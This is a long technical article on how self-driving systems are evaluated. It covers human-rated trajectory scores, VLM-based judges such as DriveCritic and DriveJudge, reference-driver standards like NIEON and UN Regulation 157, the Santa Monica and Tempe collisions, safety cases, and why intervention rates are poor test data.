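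The tolerance can also hide a collision. In the example with the worker 28 metres ahead, the initial speed is 10 m/s and the lengthwise limits are 3.8 metres after three seconds and 6.8 metres after five. Suppose the human driver's stop has a rating of 10. The model that stops early is 2.2 and 5 metres off at those times, and the model that hits the worker is 1.4 and 4 metres off. Both are within the limits, and *WOD-E2E* takes the highest result, so both models score 10. Waymo made the lengthwise limits generous because it is hard to judge distance from camera images, but a difference of a few metres determines whether the car stops in time. A separate collision check would catch this error wherever the scene has labelled objects.

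Waymo has tested whether RFS agrees with closed-loop results. In the supplement to the CVPR 2026 paper *WOD-E2E*, the car followed fixed trajectories in the simulator Waymax while other road users reacted to it. RFS identified the same best trajectory as the closed-loop measures in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for ADE. This is a clear advantage for human ratings, but the car couldn't change its plan during the simulation, and the closed-loop measures included leaving the road, which *WOD-E2E* itself describes as justified in some emergencies.

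Among 19 models submitted to the leaderboard, ADE and RFS were only loosely related. WayNet had one of the smallest displacement errors, 2.8 metres, but a lower RFS than most. Poutine, whose developers used RFS as the reward in training, had the highest RFS among the models with detailed reports, 7.99. AutoVLA, whose developers used ADE as the reward, scored 7.56. Poutine may drive better, or it may partly have learned where the RFS tolerances lie. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, so the comparison can continue.

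### DriveCritic: choosing between two trajectories

A trained AI model could judge new scenes without a rater. Song and colleagues built DriveCritic, a VLM that picks the better of two trajectories for the same scene. It receives images from three front-facing cameras, an overhead map showing both trajectories, the car's speed and acceleration, and the EPDMS subscores for progress and lane keeping.

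They trained and tested it on 5,730 pairs of NAVSIM trajectories that they expected EPDMS to score incorrectly. One trajectory in each pair is the path the human driver took. In the first group of pairs, one trajectory leaves the centre of the lane and makes more progress, while the other stays in the lane. In the second group, the human driver made less progress, and both trajectories have perfect scores on all the other subscores.

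The paper's main author judged all 1,166 test pairs alone, after discarding those that seemed too ambiguous. EPDMS agreed with these judgements in 41.4% of pairs, GPT-5 in 55.2% and DriveCritic in 76.0%. EPDMS scored low partly because of how the team chose the pairs. In the second group, EPDMS always prefers the trajectory with more progress, so it disagreed with the author in the 304 of 503 pairs where the author preferred the slower one.

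DriveCritic's 76.0% is lower than the 78.2% that a program would score by always picking the human path, which the author preferred in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. DriveCritic isn't told which path is the human one, but its training labels favoured that path in every pair of the first group, and it may have learned to recognise it. When the team swapped the order of the two paths, DriveCritic's choice changed in 18% of pairs.

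### DriveJudge: choosing which rules apply

VLMs are poor at measuring distances in a picture, and programs that measure distances have no sense of context. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, divide the work accordingly. Their VLM gets the front camera view and an overhead map, and labels each of seven EPDMS-style rules as useful or questionable for the scene. A program then calculates the score from the useful ones:

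score = (product of (g × s + 1 − g) over the strict rules) × (sum of g × w × s over the other rules) / (sum of g × w over the other rules)

Here s is the subscore for a rule, w is its weight, and g is 1 if the rule is useful and 0 if it is questionable. The strict rules concern collisions, the drivable area and driving direction. If a strict rule is questionable, its factor is 1. Any other questionable rule is left out of the average.

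In the example of the stopped lorry, the VLM should switch off the lane-keeping term. With a comfort weight of 2, the trajectory that goes around the lorry then scores (4.5 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.96, and the one that creeps up behind it scores 0.83. Unlike the human filter, this method doesn't depend on what the recorded driver did.

To train and test the VLM, the team searched a public Nvidia collection of more than 300,000 clips for moments when human driving scored badly under the rules. Raters judged whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances and briefly explained why. They labelled 10,732 segments, which the team cut into 33,577 two-second windows. The raters accepted a driver who crossed a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck, but not one who stayed in the opposite lane too long.

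Only 15.3% of the windows counted as failures, so a low score is a poor reason to call a human driver's behaviour unreasonable. The other 85% is not the rules' overall error rate, because the sample leaves out the ordinary driving that the rules score highly.

The raters' verdicts also provided the training labels. If raters found the driving reasonable and a rule gave it a low score, the VLM learned to switch that rule off in similar scenes. If they found it unreasonable, all the rules stayed on. A second round of training used preference pairs from DriveCritic.

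The team tested how well each judge separated reasonable from unreasonable driving in 1,083 samples, of which 23.3% were failures. The main measure is the AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen reasonable drive scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect judge gets 100.

| Judge | AUC | Correct verdicts with a pass mark of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 57.7 | 54.8% |
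| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.6 | 65.7% |
| Simple image classifier trained on the raters' verdicts | 58.4 | 73.6% |
| DriveJudge (8 billion parameters) | 78.9 | 83.5% |

A judge that approves everything would be right 76.7% of the time, so GPT-5.4's result in the last column is less impressive than it looks. Its AUC shows that its scores didn't separate good from bad driving at all. EPDMS was at a disadvantage in this test because the team had picked the samples for their low rule scores, so its scores could vary little between them. Its 57.7 probably understates how well it would do on ordinary driving.

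Two further experiments with a smaller version of DriveJudge show that the raters' verdicts and the calculated rules both contributed to the improvement. This version's AUC was 56.1 before training on the verdicts, slightly below that of EPDMS, and 78.0 afterwards. A similarly trained VLM that gave a score directly, without the rules, reached 68.7.

Sun and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on DriveCritic's pairs, after removing 304 of the 1,166 as ambiguous. DriveJudge chose the preferred trajectory in 82.8% of the remaining pairs, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic, 70.5% for plain displacement error and 56.5% for EPDMS. Displacement error scored higher than EPDMS here because it measures distance from the human path, which is one of the two trajectories in each pair. It therefore always ranks the human path first, and its 70.5% is the share of pairs in which people preferred that path.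 It would not have this advantage if the two trajectories came from different models.

That figure corresponds to 608 of the remaining 862 pairs, down from 912 before the removal, so the human path must have been preferred in all 304 removed pairs. DriveCritic had labelled a slower human driver as preferable in exactly 304 pairs where both trajectories obeyed the other rules. Sun and colleagues describe the removed pairs as cases where the difference hardly mattered, such as creeping forward or standing still. But if they removed that whole group, the test no longer checks whether a judge can recognise when caution is better than progress.

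All of these tests are open-loop, and the main one contains only human driving. Sun and colleagues haven't shown that DriveJudge detects the mistakes that driving models make, or that models with higher scores drive better in closed loop. When they scored eight versions of recent models on NAVSIM's standard test, the scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.92 with DriveJudge and from 0.82 to 0.87 with EPDMS. The two rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring models. Sun and colleagues take the small gaps between the models' scores as a sign that the test is becoming too easy. On the harder test by Cao and colleagues, the best score in March 2026 was 56.6 out of 100.

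DriveJudge can excuse a car for breaking one of its seven rules, but it can't penalise a fault that none of them covers. No rule covers traffic lights, although the paper lists running a red light as an example of unreasonable driving. At the STOP paddle, the VLM could switch off the progress rule so that a car that stops gets full marks, but a car that drives past at a safe distance would also get full marks.

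## Which driver should set the standard?

A rater who calls a trajectory reasonable is comparing it with what some driver would have done, but raters may have different drivers in mind. One may think of an ordinary commuter, another of someone who never looks away from the road, and a third of a parent who slows down outside a school before any child is in sight. Regulators also have to choose which driver to use as the standard when they decide which cars may drive without a human.

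*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of standard from ISO 34502, which covers scenario tests. The first limits how often a car may behave dangerously, such as once in so many hours. The second uses a reference driver, and requires the car to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human could have prevented. The reference driver can be used to judge a single scene, whereas the limit applies to a whole fleet over a long time.

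### The average driver

The average driver's record is measured as crashes or injuries per mile driven, and it includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose such people drive a fifth of all miles and crash five times as often per mile as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 times that of sober, alert drivers, so a car that only matches the average crashes 80% more often per mile than they do.

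The pass mark also depends on the country. In 2023, there were 12.6 road deaths per billion vehicle miles in the United States and about 4.9 in Great Britain, according to the two governments' statistics. A self-driving car that matched the US average would have more than two and a half times the British death rate.

Testers also have to decide which crashes to count. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers. Their results for crashes with any damage or injury were inconclusive because a matching human rate was hard to estimate. Such crashes make up most of a driverless fleet's record. Waymo reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). More than 80% caused no apparent injuries, and in 82 of them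 the Waymo was standing still.

Removing bad driving from the human rate is harder than it looks. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, cite a study in which drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to be distracted by something else.

### An always-attentive driver

Waymo avoids this problem by using NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), a model of a driver who is never distracted. A conflict here is a situation in which somebody does something surprising and a collision will follow unless someone brakes or swerves. Waymo's researchers acknowledge that no real driver is always attentive, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

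The simulation first runs Waymo's own car up to the conflict, and the model driver then takes over at the same place and speed. People mark two moments in the scene: T₁, when the first surprising evidence appears, and T₂, when that evidence is complete. The response time is

response time = a + b × (T₂ − T₁)

where a and b come from recordings of human crashes and near-crashes. With invented values of a = 0.4 seconds and b = 0.7, the model driver responds after 0.6 seconds if the evidence builds up in 0.3 seconds, as when the car in front brakes abruptly. If another car drifts across over two seconds, the response takes 1.8 seconds.

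The model driver then brakes, with deceleration rising by 30 m/s² per second until it reaches its maximum of 8.3 m/s² after 0.28 seconds. The simulator also tries braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and uses the best of the three outcomes. This favours the model driver, since a real driver has to choose a direction without knowing the outcome.

Waymo compares the number of collisions and serious injuries within groups of similar scenes, and its car must do at least as well as the model driver in each group. Engineers can make the test stricter by lowering *a*, and Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles. In 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the simulated Waymo avoided 12 collisions and the model driver avoided 10. A difference of two is weak evidence, but Scanlon and colleagues also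 report that the Waymo had the lower risk of serious injury in every conflict.

T₁ depends on what the driver expected, so the formula is less objective than it looks. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) treats surprise as a violation of expectations, such as those about how another road user will behave. A driver who expects children to run out from between stopped cars will be less surprised when one does. Whoever sets the model driver's initial expectations therefore decides how much world knowledge it has.

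### "Competent and careful" in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Its guidance describes the competent and careful driver with fixed numbers. The driver notices a car cutting in once it is 0.375 metres away from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and starts braking 0.75 seconds later. Deceleration reaches 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², after another 0.6 seconds. The system must avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided.

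Suppose the system is driving at 60 km/h and a car cuts in at a steady 40 km/h. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver brakes and by another 3.6 metres before the two speeds match. A collision is therefore preventable if the gap was more than 10 metres when the driver noticed the car. A system that hits the car fails if that gap was 12 metres, but not if it was 8 metres.

Two laboratories that use these numbers will get the same verdict. Scanlon and colleagues object that real response times depend on the situation, so a fixed time may not predict what people would do. The guidance also covers only a car cutting in, a car leaving the lane and a car braking ahead, so it provides no numbers for a worker with a STOP paddle.

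### "Careful and competent" in British law

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making driverless cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also requires an acceptably low risk that the car will commit a traffic offence. The Act gives no numbers for either standard.

British courts have long used a similar standard for people. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. Courts consider both what the driver should have been aware of and what the driver knew. This test could be demanding if regulators applied it to driverless cars, because a car's map may contain every school in the city.

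Unlike the numbers in Regulation 157, the British standard covers how someone drives before a hazard appears. But a court applies it after the event, with time to consider the details, while an engineer has to choose a speed beforehand.

### The law as written

A speed limit is easy to check, since 24 mph in a 25-mph zone is within it and 26 is not. But limits partly reflect how people drive, because American engineers often set them near the speed that 85% of drivers stay below. California's basic speed law also prohibits driving faster than is reasonable for the visibility, the traffic and the road. To apply that law, a court has to compare the driver's speed with what a reasonable driver would have done.

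Ordinary drivers also break clear rules. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that six vehicles, including a Waymo, passed a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing in Austin on 12 January 2026. A car that copied the drivers around it would have passed the bus too.

### The Santa Monica collision

The standards lead to different verdicts on the Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. At about 8:30 a.m., the Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of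 the fifth, went around its front and crossed quickly behind the large SUV ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but still hit her near its front-right headlight.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts a fully attentive human's impact speed at about 14 mph, compared with under 6 mph for Waymo's own car. It attributes the 14 mph figure to the company's unnamed "peer-reviewed model," whose description fits NIEON.

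The published braking values show that these speeds differ because of a small difference in timing. The model driver needs 2.1 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph and 4.1 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A car at 17 mph covers the extra two metres in about a quarter of a second, so if the Waymo braked as hard as the model driver, it started braking about a quarter of a second sooner.

Philip Koopman accepts that such models are useful but objects that they start too late. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he says the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver, who adjusts to visible risks before there is anyone to brake for. He argues that a child appearing from between cars at school drop-off is an ordinary event. He also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

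NIEON can't be used to test this objection, because its model driver approaches at the same speed as the Waymo. The following table shows what happens if that speed changes. It assumes that the model driver responds in one second, the Waymo responds in 0.75 seconds, and both brake as described above. Under these assumptions, the results match the reported speeds only if the girl appears when the car is 9.7 metres from the point of impact.

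| Approach speed | Model driver hits at | Waymo hits at |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 mph | 24.5 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph | 6 mph |
| 15 mph | 7 mph | Stops in time |
| 14 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A human approaching at 14 mph would have stopped in time, despite responding later than the Waymo that hit her. The highest speed from which the human could stop in time is about 14 to 15 mph for response times between 0.75 and 1.5 seconds. At 25 mph, the Waymo still does slightly better than the model driver, so beating the model isn't evidence that the approach speed was safe.

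The table leaves out the girl's own movement, so it probably makes the outcomes for slower cars look worse than they would have been. She came from the Waymo's left, and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost passed in front of it. A car that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her without stopping.

Waymo's own research supports the view that anticipation matters. Scanlon and colleagues list managing hidden areas and keeping to the speed limit among the ways good drivers avoid conflicts. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) reports that the company's simulated car prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal collisions in Chandler without any urgent manoeuvre. The NIEON comparison leaves out this kind of anticipation by design.

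Koopman weakens his objection by giving no speed. The Waymo was already 8 mph below the limit, and after a collision it is easy to say that a driver should have gone slower. One clue to a suitable speed is the 15-mph school zone that had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact. A driver who kept to 15 mph for another two seconds would have passed the queue at that speed. Researchers could get better evidence by measuring how fast people drive past the same queue on other school mornings. Koopman also suggests that a careful driver might have taken another route. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that school districts in Atlanta and Austin have asked Waymo not to offer rides during pick-up and drop-off, though their reason was how its cars behave around school buses.

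Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* presents the careful and competent driver as a stronger standard than NIEON. It is more accurately called a different standard, because a careful driver who checks a mirror at the wrong moment responds later than NIEON but may have been driving slowly enough that the delay doesn't matter. A driverless car could reasonably be required to meet both.

| Standard | Verdict on the Santa Monica collision |
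|---|---|
| Average driver | None, because one collision says almost nothing about a rate |
| Always-attentive driver | Pass, on Waymo's figures |
| UN Regulation 157 | Does not apply, since it covers motorways |
| Careful and competent driver | Depends on whether 17 mph was too fast beside the queue |
| Law as written | Below the posted limit at impact, but the basic speed law leaves the same question open |

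The federal investigations have not settled that question. NHTSA opened its case on 28 January to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). It asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and recognise groups of children, but the published copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers. The NTSB's preliminary account of 3 March gives no probable cause. It confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no impact speed, so the figures of 6 and 14 mph still come only from Waymo. A Reuters report of 9 November in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the NHTSA case but no outcome.

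### How much do people disagree?

If experienced drivers disagree about the right speed past a queue of cars outside a school, a test that stores one speed as correct will fail some good drivers. Testers can measure the disagreement by giving several raters the same scenes. Raw agreement is misleading when most of the driving is fine, because two raters who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

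κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of scenes on which the raters agree and c is the share expected by chance. In the DriveJudge test, 76.7% of the samples counted as reasonable driving. Two raters who each approved that share at random would agree on 0.767² + 0.233² = 64% of them. If real raters agreed on 80%, κ would be (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.44, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

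Nobody can calculate this for DriveCritic's test pairs because only one person judged them. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou and colleagues, 2021) is a better example for such tests to follow. Several annotators compared different ways of driving through the same 92 scenes, so the dataset records where they disagreed.

Averaging the ratings hides disagreement among raters. If five people rate a trajectory 9, 9, 9, 3 and 3, the mean is 6.6, the same as for ratings of 7, 7, 7, 6 and 6. But two people consider the driving bad only in the first case, and they may have noticed a danger that the other three missed.

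Drivers can behave very differently under the same law. Japanese drivers must stop for pedestrians waiting at a crossing without traffic lights. When the Japan Automobile Federation watched such crossings in 2018, only 8.6% of drivers stopped nationally. The rate was 58.6% in Nagano prefecture and 0.9% in Tochigi. By 2024 the national rate had risen to 53%. A car trained to match the average driver in 2018 would have learned not to stop. Even in 2024, nearly half of its training examples would have shown drivers breaking the law.

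Pedestrians' behaviour differs between countries too. Pelé and colleagues (2017) watched crossings in Strasbourg, France, and Nagoya, Japan, and found that about 42% of pedestrians crossed on red in Strasbourg, compared with about 2% in Nagoya. A driver approaching a green light therefore has good reason to watch the kerb more closely in Strasbourg than in Nagoya. Two cities can't represent whole countries, but the difference shows why a developer can't assume that a response rated as careful in one place will be careful in another.

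### Approving responses that no test list covers

Neither a reference driver nor a panel of raters can assess every scene in advance, so approval has to rest partly on an argument about the scenes nobody tested. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, sets out what that argument must cover but includes no driving test or pass mark. The developer writes a safety case, which breaks the claim that the car is acceptably safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The developer must address each hazard and common mistake listed in the standard or give a reason for leaving it out, and an independent assessor checks the result.

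For the junction with the roadworks, one claim might be that the car obeys flaggers. Supporting claims would be that it recognises a flagger in poor light, keeps following an order when a lorry hides the flagger, and stops without causing a collision behind it. The developer can use methods from ISO 21448 to find weaknesses in these claims. If the developer has tested the car with flaggers but never with a firefighter directing traffic, they have to explain in the safety case why the car would still respond correctly, for example because it responds to the gesture and the uniform instead of the paddle.

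UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking their claims after the cars are on the road, which they can do only if someone notices when the cars fail. Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that a car disobeys a flagger at most once in 10,000 encounters. If that is true and the failures are independent, four or more failures in 10,000 encounters would occur about 2% of the time. Four recorded failures in that many encounters would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, and the developer would have to revise the car or the argument.

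The UN rules for driverless systems, adopted in June 2026, also rely on a safety case. They come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One is a regulation under the 1958 agreement, which European countries and Japan use for vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in late 2026 because governments have six months to object before a new regulation can take effect. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. It has no effect on carmakers until a country writes it into its own law.

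The UN threshold is the absence of unreasonable risk, so an approval authority has to judge whether the manufacturer's safety case covers enough of the situations the car may meet. Two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case. Under Britain's 2024 Act, a company remains responsible after approval for how its authorised cars drive, and government inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame.

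A safety case can at least let people have this disagreement earlier. Before sending its cars past schools, a developer would have to state how fast they will pass a queue of vehicles at drop-off time and explain why. An assessor could then question a speed of 17 mph before any child had stepped into the road.

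## How does a supervising human driver change the test?

In supervised driver assistance, the person whose judgement serves as the standard is also in the car, so safety depends on the driver and the system together. If the system misreads a worker's STOP paddle, the driver may brake in time to prevent any injury, and the error may then leave no record. The same error can kill someone if the driver is looking at a phone.

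A simple formula describes the pair:

uncorrected errors per mile = system errors per mile × share of errors the driver misses

Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver fails to correct one in 100. The pair has an uncorrected error every 100,000 miles. An update then cuts the system's errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver watches less closely and fails to correct one in ten. The pair still has an uncorrected error every 100,000 miles, although any test of the system alone would show a large improvement.

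### Attention falls as the system improves

Psychologists call this decline automation complacency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its final report on a fatal Uber crash, reviews the research. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, and they are more complacent in complex tasks than in simple ones. Researchers have found automation complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB had found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. The agency had also named inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes involving Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

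Carmakers try to counter complacency with cameras that watch the driver's face, and they choose how strict the monitoring is. Version 15 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which requires driver supervision despite its name, reached its first customers in November 2026. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe camera monitoring that now works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses. They also describe less strict monitoring in the driving profiles for higher speeds.

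### How long does the driver have?

Even an attentive driver can't see what the computer has misunderstood. As the car approaches the worker under the green light, the driver sees the paddle but doesn't know whether the system has understood it. The first sign of trouble is that the car fails to brake where it normally would. From then until the last moment at which hard braking still works, the driver has

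time = (v / 2) × (1 / a − 1 / b)

where v is the speed, a the car's usual braking and b the hardest braking possible.

At 50 km/h, a car that usually brakes at 2 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 12 metres. If the car doesn't start braking at its usual point, the driver has the 36 metres in between, or 2.6 seconds, to notice and brake. If the car usually brakes at 4 m/s², the driver has only 0.9 seconds. A system that usually brakes late is therefore harder to supervise, even if it always stops.

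A display can help if it shows the car's planned actions early enough. Tesla's older display drew the cars and other objects that FSD had detected, so a driver could notice that the worker was missing. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) describes the display that replaces it in version 15, a realistic generated video with arrows for planned turns. The arrows could reveal a wrong turn before it happens. But a lifelike picture of the worker doesn't show whether the car will stop, and checking the display takes the driver's eyes off the road.

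### Why a confident misreading gives no warning

A warning would give the driver more time, but the computer can only warn about problems it detects. Some are fairly easy to detect, such as a camera that has stopped sending images. Others show up as uncertainty in a network's output. A program can alert the driver whenever the network's highest probability is below, say, 80%, as when it gives a traffic light a 55% probability of being green and 45% of being red.

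At the roadworks junction, the network might report a green light with 99% confidence and a pedestrian with 98%. Both labels are right, but the system wrongly treats the worker as an ordinary pedestrian and follows the light. Neither confidence value reflects that error, so the car drives on without an alert, just as it would if it had read the scene correctly. Raising the alert threshold to 99.5% would produce alerts all day at ordinary junctions, and drivers would learn to ignore them.

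Testers can measure this gap by staging scenes the system is known to misread and counting how often it warns the driver before the error. If it misreads 50 scenes and warns in 30, the driver has to catch the other 20 unaided.

### Experiments on takeover

In a typical takeover experiment, people sit in a driving simulator while the computer drives, and they are often occupied with a game or a text. When an alert signals them to take over, the researchers time how long they take to brake or steer. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). The average time was about 2.7 seconds, and averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People were slower with a phone in their hand and faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert was audible or vibrating, and when they had already done a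 takeover in the same experiment.

That last effect means the averages may understate takeover times on real roads, where the takeover that matters could be the driver's first in months. Most of the studies also alerted the driver, but a system that confidently misreads a scene gives no alert. And the studies measure time only to the first brake or steering input, which may be the wrong one.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues tested whether supervising drivers would intervene without an alert. On a test track, participants supervised a car that drove reliably for about half an hour, then headed for an obstacle in its lane without reacting. Of 76 participants, 21 (28%) crashed, although they were looking at the obstacle. Reminders kept participants' eyes on the road, but some had come to expect the car to deal with whatever they saw. A camera that checks where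 drivers are looking would have rated these people as attentive.

Surveys suggest that many owners also misjudge what their systems can do. In *What's in a Name?* (2020), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh asked 2,005 US drivers about five product names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names. A later IIHS survey of 600 regular users found that 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% with Nissan's ProPILOT were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. These surveys didn't measure how people behave at the wheel.

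### The Tempe crash of 2018

The best-documented failure of a computer and its human supervisor occurred on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. Uber was developing a driverless system, but an operator sat behind the wheel with the same task as the driver of a Level 2 car. According to the NTSB, the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

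| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately still and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
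| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions, but it discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. After each change, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement. The classification also determined which goal the software assigned to an object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. It did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, although the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, and it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

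Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. The pause was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms. The operator got no alert when it began. After the pause, the car would brake firmly only if that could still prevent the collision. In this crash it could not, so the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

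The recorded speeds allow an estimate of how much the pause mattered. The car was about 22 metres from her when the pause began. If it had braked at once within Uber's limits at the time, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking would have built up so slowly. Under the limit Uber adopted later, which let braking increase by 20 m/s² per second, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. The slow build-up therefore mattered more than the pause, although both came from a wish to avoid false alarms.

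The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. She steered 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for weak supervision of its operators. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn and rarely checked video from the driver-facing camera. It had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars interfered with each other.

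Uber stopped road testing the next day and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had put two people in each car, installed a device that chimed when the driver looked away, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, accounted for the possibility that people might cross anywhere, and no longer suppressed braking. The NTSB also wanted federal oversight of such tests. NHTSA (2020) is the regulator's reply to the NTSB's recommendations, the first of which concerns requirements for companies that test developmental systems.

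### Why interventions are poor test data

When a driver takes over, testers can no longer observe what the car would have done. If the driver brakes 40 metres from the worker, nobody knows whether the car would have stopped at 20. The same software can also have very different intervention rates with different drivers, because a nervous driver may take over at every set of roadworks and a relaxed one only when the car is about to hit something.

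The published intervention rate can improve as driving becomes more dangerous. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors in 100,000 miles. Attentive drivers correct 95 of them, so there is one intervention every 1,053 miles. A year later the software is unchanged, but complacent drivers correct only 60, so there is one every 1,667 miles. The published rate has improved by 58%, while uncorrected errors have risen from 5 to 40.

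Asking drivers why they took over doesn't reliably separate serious cases from trivial ones. Version 14 of FSD made them choose between "Parking", "Navigation", "Critical" and "Other". According to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026), many owners said the menu annoyed them so much that they always chose "Critical". Version 15 removed the menu. The article is from the trade press and gives no numbers, but even a modest share of such answers would distort a count of rare, serious events.

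These problems make Tesla's main claim for version 15 hard to interpret. The company says the new version improved the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* points out that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or named the baseline. The figure presumably comes from Tesla's own testing, since the first ordinary customers were only just receiving the software.

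Crash rates avoid the problem of deciding what counts as an intervention, but they measure the system and its supervising driver together. Tesla counts one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged. It estimates one per 0.66 million miles for the average US driver, which is about nine times the FSD rate. Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on had one per 2.0 million miles, or three times the FSD rate. Nobody has independently audited these numbers. They also don't measure how FSD would drive alone, because they leave out every collision that a driver prevented.

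Whether a crash is attributed to the system also depends on how far back the count looks. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA, in its visibility investigation, asks about the preceding 15 seconds. If a driver notices too late that the car is in the wrong lane and takes control eight seconds before a collision, the crash appears only in NHTSA's count.

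Drivers can also make things worse by taking over. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, July 2026) describes such a case. Outsiders often can't tell whether the driver or the system was at fault. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three further deaths in federal filings that list Autopilot or FSD as engaged, but the published records are redacted.

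### Replaying the takeover in simulation

Simulation can partly show what the software would have done if the driver had not taken over. Engineers load the recording up to the moment of the takeover, then let the software continue alone. If the simulated car stops for the worker, the driver was just being cautious, but if it drives on, the engineers have found an error that caused no harm.

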